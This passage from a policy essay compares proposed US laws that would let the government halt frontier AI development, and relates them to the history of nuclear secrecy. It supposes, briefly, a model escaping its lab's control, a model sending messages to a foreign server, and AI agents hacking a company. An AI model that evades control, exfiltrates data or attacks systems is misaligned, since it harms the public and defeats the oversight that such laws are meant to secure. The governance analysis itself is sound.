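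Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer, made a related objection to nuclear secrecy in 1953. He told Congress that electronics, chemistry and aircraft mattered just as much to national security, yet nobody had placed special restrictions on those sciences. He thought atomic energy was the exception because it had frightened people in 1945. AI has more in common with the other fields he named than with atomic energy.

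In other ways the comparison is better than critics allow. The government controlled what American companies did with centrifuges and laser fusion for years, even though both were commercial technologies with peaceful uses and foreign scientists were working on them too. A lab with a takeoff lead may also hold methods that only a few hundred people know. If the lead is large but temporary, a secrecy law might need to work for only a year or two.

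Even temporary secrecy can fail because knowledge "walks around with people," as Wellerstein told Scienceline. Censorship can also reveal what it is meant to hide. In 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing articles on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* also showed the world that Morland had got the physics right. If the government ordered the suppression of one particular AI paper, foreign labs would likewise learn which idea to pursue.

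### Proposals to treat AI the same way

People who want nuclear-style controls on AI usually worry about China, terrorists, or the technology itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that labs were guarding their algorithmic secrets far too loosely, and he compared the stakes to those of early fission research. He expected the government to end up running an AI project. In a report for the State Department the same year, the company Gladstone AI recommended that officials urgently consider making it illegal to publish the weights of powerful models. Both proposals rely on the idea behind Restricted Data, that some knowledge is too dangerous for its owner alone to decide who receives it.

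Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in technology companies, is among the best-known opponents of applying such secrecy to AI. He said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI. He says the conversation helped persuade him to support Donald Trump. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits on the spread of AI would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building a given model keeps falling. They also argue that such limits would concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to have the technology.

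The opponents are right about AI research in general, but their argument is weaker for a single lab far ahead of the rest, whose methods are not yet widespread. A law limited to such a lab would be easier to enforce and to defend in court, especially if Congress avoided the Atomic Energy Act's main defect by stating plainly that the law covers private research. Congress would also have to decide who pays when the government bars a company from using what it has discovered. The Commission avoided that question in 1967 because the centrifuge companies did not sue.

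## Bills that would create a power to halt or take over AI development

In 2025 and 2026, members of Congress proposed several bills that would let the government halt advanced AI work. One would also make labs hand over their model weights. None of the main bills would create an AI version of the nuclear secrecy rules or let officials order a lab to work for them. Congress had passed none of these bills by December 5, 2026. Any still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

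### The main proposals

| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | A new cabinet department |
| What triggers a halt | Refusing to take part in government testing | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | An imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Automatic until the department has set its rules, then a lack of approval |
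| What the government can halt | Release | Development, release and internal use | Release or use | Development and release |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison | Contempt of court, since a judge gives the order | A "corporate death penalty," and up to 20 years in prison |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing program and, on request, provide the system's code, training data and weights. The bill bans release only by labs that do not take part, so a lab could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

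The bill mentions nationalization once. The testing program would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures," if superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The bill would not authorize nationalization, so Congress would have to pass another law to authorize it. As of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the bill since the Senate referred it to committee on the day it was introduced.

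The main frontier-safety bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or cyber weapon, committing an attack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

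The Commerce Secretary could halt work on such a model in four steps:

1. Provisional order. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and can skip advance notice if the danger is too close. The order takes effect when the lab receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
2. Hearing. The lab has 10 days to ask for one, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. Commerce has to show "adequate evidence" for the order.
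3. Final order. The Secretary makes a full written finding and can halt the work for 90 days, then renew the order any number of times with a new finding each time.
4. Court. The lab can now sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Suing does not suspend the order.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be close, but the disaster itself may not have to be. Lawyers for a lab would argue that this reading gives the word "imminent" almost no effect.

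Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before acting. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department and would have to consider the harm to the developer, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the casualty and damage thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

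The strictest proposal is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and review procedures. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill had no number when they unveiled it on September 23.

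The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block models. Sanders' separate proposal for the government to own stock in AI companies comes closest to a takeover, but it does not address emergencies.

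Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Hawley-Blumenthal bill provides for compensation. A lab under a FRONTIER order might recover nothing, like the wartime gold mine owners. A lab that had to give the Energy Department its weights would have a better claim. The Sanders-Casar agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That would be a total loss for the owner, but the government might not have to pay for it either. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried an apple tree disease without paying the cedars' owners what the trees were worth.

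### Approval beforehand and proof before a judge

The Sanders-Casar bill and Anthropic's draft differ most in design, because the bill requires a lab to get approval while the draft requires the government to prove its case.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the lab would have to stop developing advanced models as soon as the law took effect. Its best model already does most of its AI research, so the new agency might well classify that model as superintelligence, which the sponsors define partly as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks. If it did, the lab would lose the model permanently. If it didn't, the lab would need an approved plan for its next model. That plan might go out of date quickly if the model doing the research kept finding better methods, and officials would have to decide which changes needed a new approval.

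Under Anthropic's draft, the lab could keep working until Commerce won in court. To win, Commerce would have to connect the model to a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, because a takeoff lead alone would not be enough. That connection is hard to show for a model used only inside the lab. If a judge took as long to rule on a petition as Judge Lin took to issue her preliminary injunction, the lab could continue its research for another 17 days.

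The choice between these designs matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the best available tests suggest a 30 percent chance that the model will escape the lab's control within a month. An agency with the power to approve or refuse would almost certainly refuse. A judge might also grant a halt, reasoning that a 30 percent chance is itself an imminent risk, or might require the government to show that an escape is likely.

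The FRONTIER Act falls between them, and its design best fits an emergency at the example lab. Commerce could halt the lab's internal use of its model within hours. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the lab violate it, including the cloud provider, and would automatically cover later models trained in substantial part on the halted model's outputs. Together, the provisional order and the first final order could keep the lab idle for 135 days before Commerce had to make a new finding. Defying them for that long would cost $1.35 billion in fines, at $10 million a day. A lab with a large lead might think that worth paying, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

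### Evidence held by the lab or kept secret

A rule that requires approval beforehand puts the burden of producing evidence on the lab, which holds it. If the lab will not show its test results, the agency can refuse to approve its plan. The lab could still submit misleading results, so the agency would need experts who could detect them.

Requiring proof in court gives a lab an incentive to disclose little. Anthropic's draft would require outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of completing an assessment, but evaluators could certify themselves, and labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available." Commerce would also have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings.

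The FRONTIER Act would give officials more information. It would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to give a licensed evaluator access to their records, staff and systems, including systems used only internally. The evaluator would report at least every six months and would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about an imminent catastrophic risk. The emergency power would take effect immediately, but developers would not need an evaluator until a year after Commerce licensed the first suitable one. For a year or more, Commerce could therefore have the authority to halt a lab without a reliable way to learn when it should.

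Employees might fill that gap. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but if a researcher saw a lab mislead its evaluator, that might not count as an incident.

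Secret government evidence causes the opposite problem. If Commerce relied on intelligence that the lab's model had been sending messages to a foreign server, it would have to give the lab "all information" it had relied on at a FRONTIER hearing, and the hearing rules contain no exception for classified material. Officials would have to reveal the intelligence, build a case without it, or let the order lapse. In court, a judge could read classified evidence in private, but may struggle to assess it when hearing only one side's experts and having to decide without deference. An agency that approves models beforehand could refuse approval without explaining why, which would protect the secret but make a bad decision very hard to challenge.

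### Whether Congress should grant the power

Supporters of an emergency power mainly argue that the danger could arrive quickly. Lieu introduced his bill after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and he says it is needed to prevent AI systems from causing "catastrophic harm." Sanders argues that letting companies build more advanced products is irresponsible when their own leaders acknowledge they are losing control. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation prefers the FRONTIER Act because it addresses the threat without writing detailed technical standards into law, so the rules can change as the models change.

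A statute could also set limits that officials do not face now. A FRONTIER order would have to state what would end it, and Congress would have to get a copy within three days. By contrast, Commerce's June 30 letter to Anthropic set no criteria for restoring the restrictions. The bill would be the "exclusive means" for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A President who used export law or the Defense Production Act for that purpose would be acting against the will of Congress, where presidential power is weakest under Justice Jackson's scheme. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed for that reason, so officials could still use other laws by saying that they were keeping a model away from Chinese intelligence, which is close to the reason they gave in June.

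The main objection is that a President could use the power to punish a company. Anthropic has good reason to worry about this after the Pentagon dispute, and Hashim reads its draft as the company's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch." Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replies that the draft overcorrects. Judges would have to consider the harm an order would cause, but not the harm to the public if they left a dangerous model alone. Anthropic defends the draft as "sensible policies," though it has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

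The FRONTIER Act is open to this objection too. No court could review the evidence for a provisional order, so Commerce could stop a lab on weak evidence for up to 45 days, almost as long as Truman held the steel mills. The bill lets courts hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. It is unclear whether they could also hear a claim that officials had used the law to retaliate against a critic, which is one of the claims Anthropic won in California. Judges dislike interpreting a law as barring constitutional claims, so they might hear such a case anyway. Congress could remove most of the danger by letting the order take effect immediately and requiring a judge to review the evidence within a week.

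Opponents also fear that the state would end up controlling the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that limits on AI concentrate power applies most strongly to the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, under which a single department could collect every frontier lab's model weights. A supportive analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), argues that the government needs such a program to keep up with a fast-changing technology. The government could learn much of what it needs by testing models on the labs' own computers, without holding a copy it could misuse. A power only to halt work carries less of this risk, since stopping a model does not give officials the use of it.

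The last objection is about competition and money. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins," and the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement but would not delay the pause until one was reached. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach."

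A pause of unknown length could well drive investors away, because a lab has to keep paying for its computers while it waits. The evidence suggests that a narrower emergency power would deter them less. Five months after the June order took Anthropic's newest models off the market, the company had the largest stock offering ever. Investors had evidently accepted some risk of a sudden shutdown, and a law with stated triggers and time limits would make that risk easier to judge.
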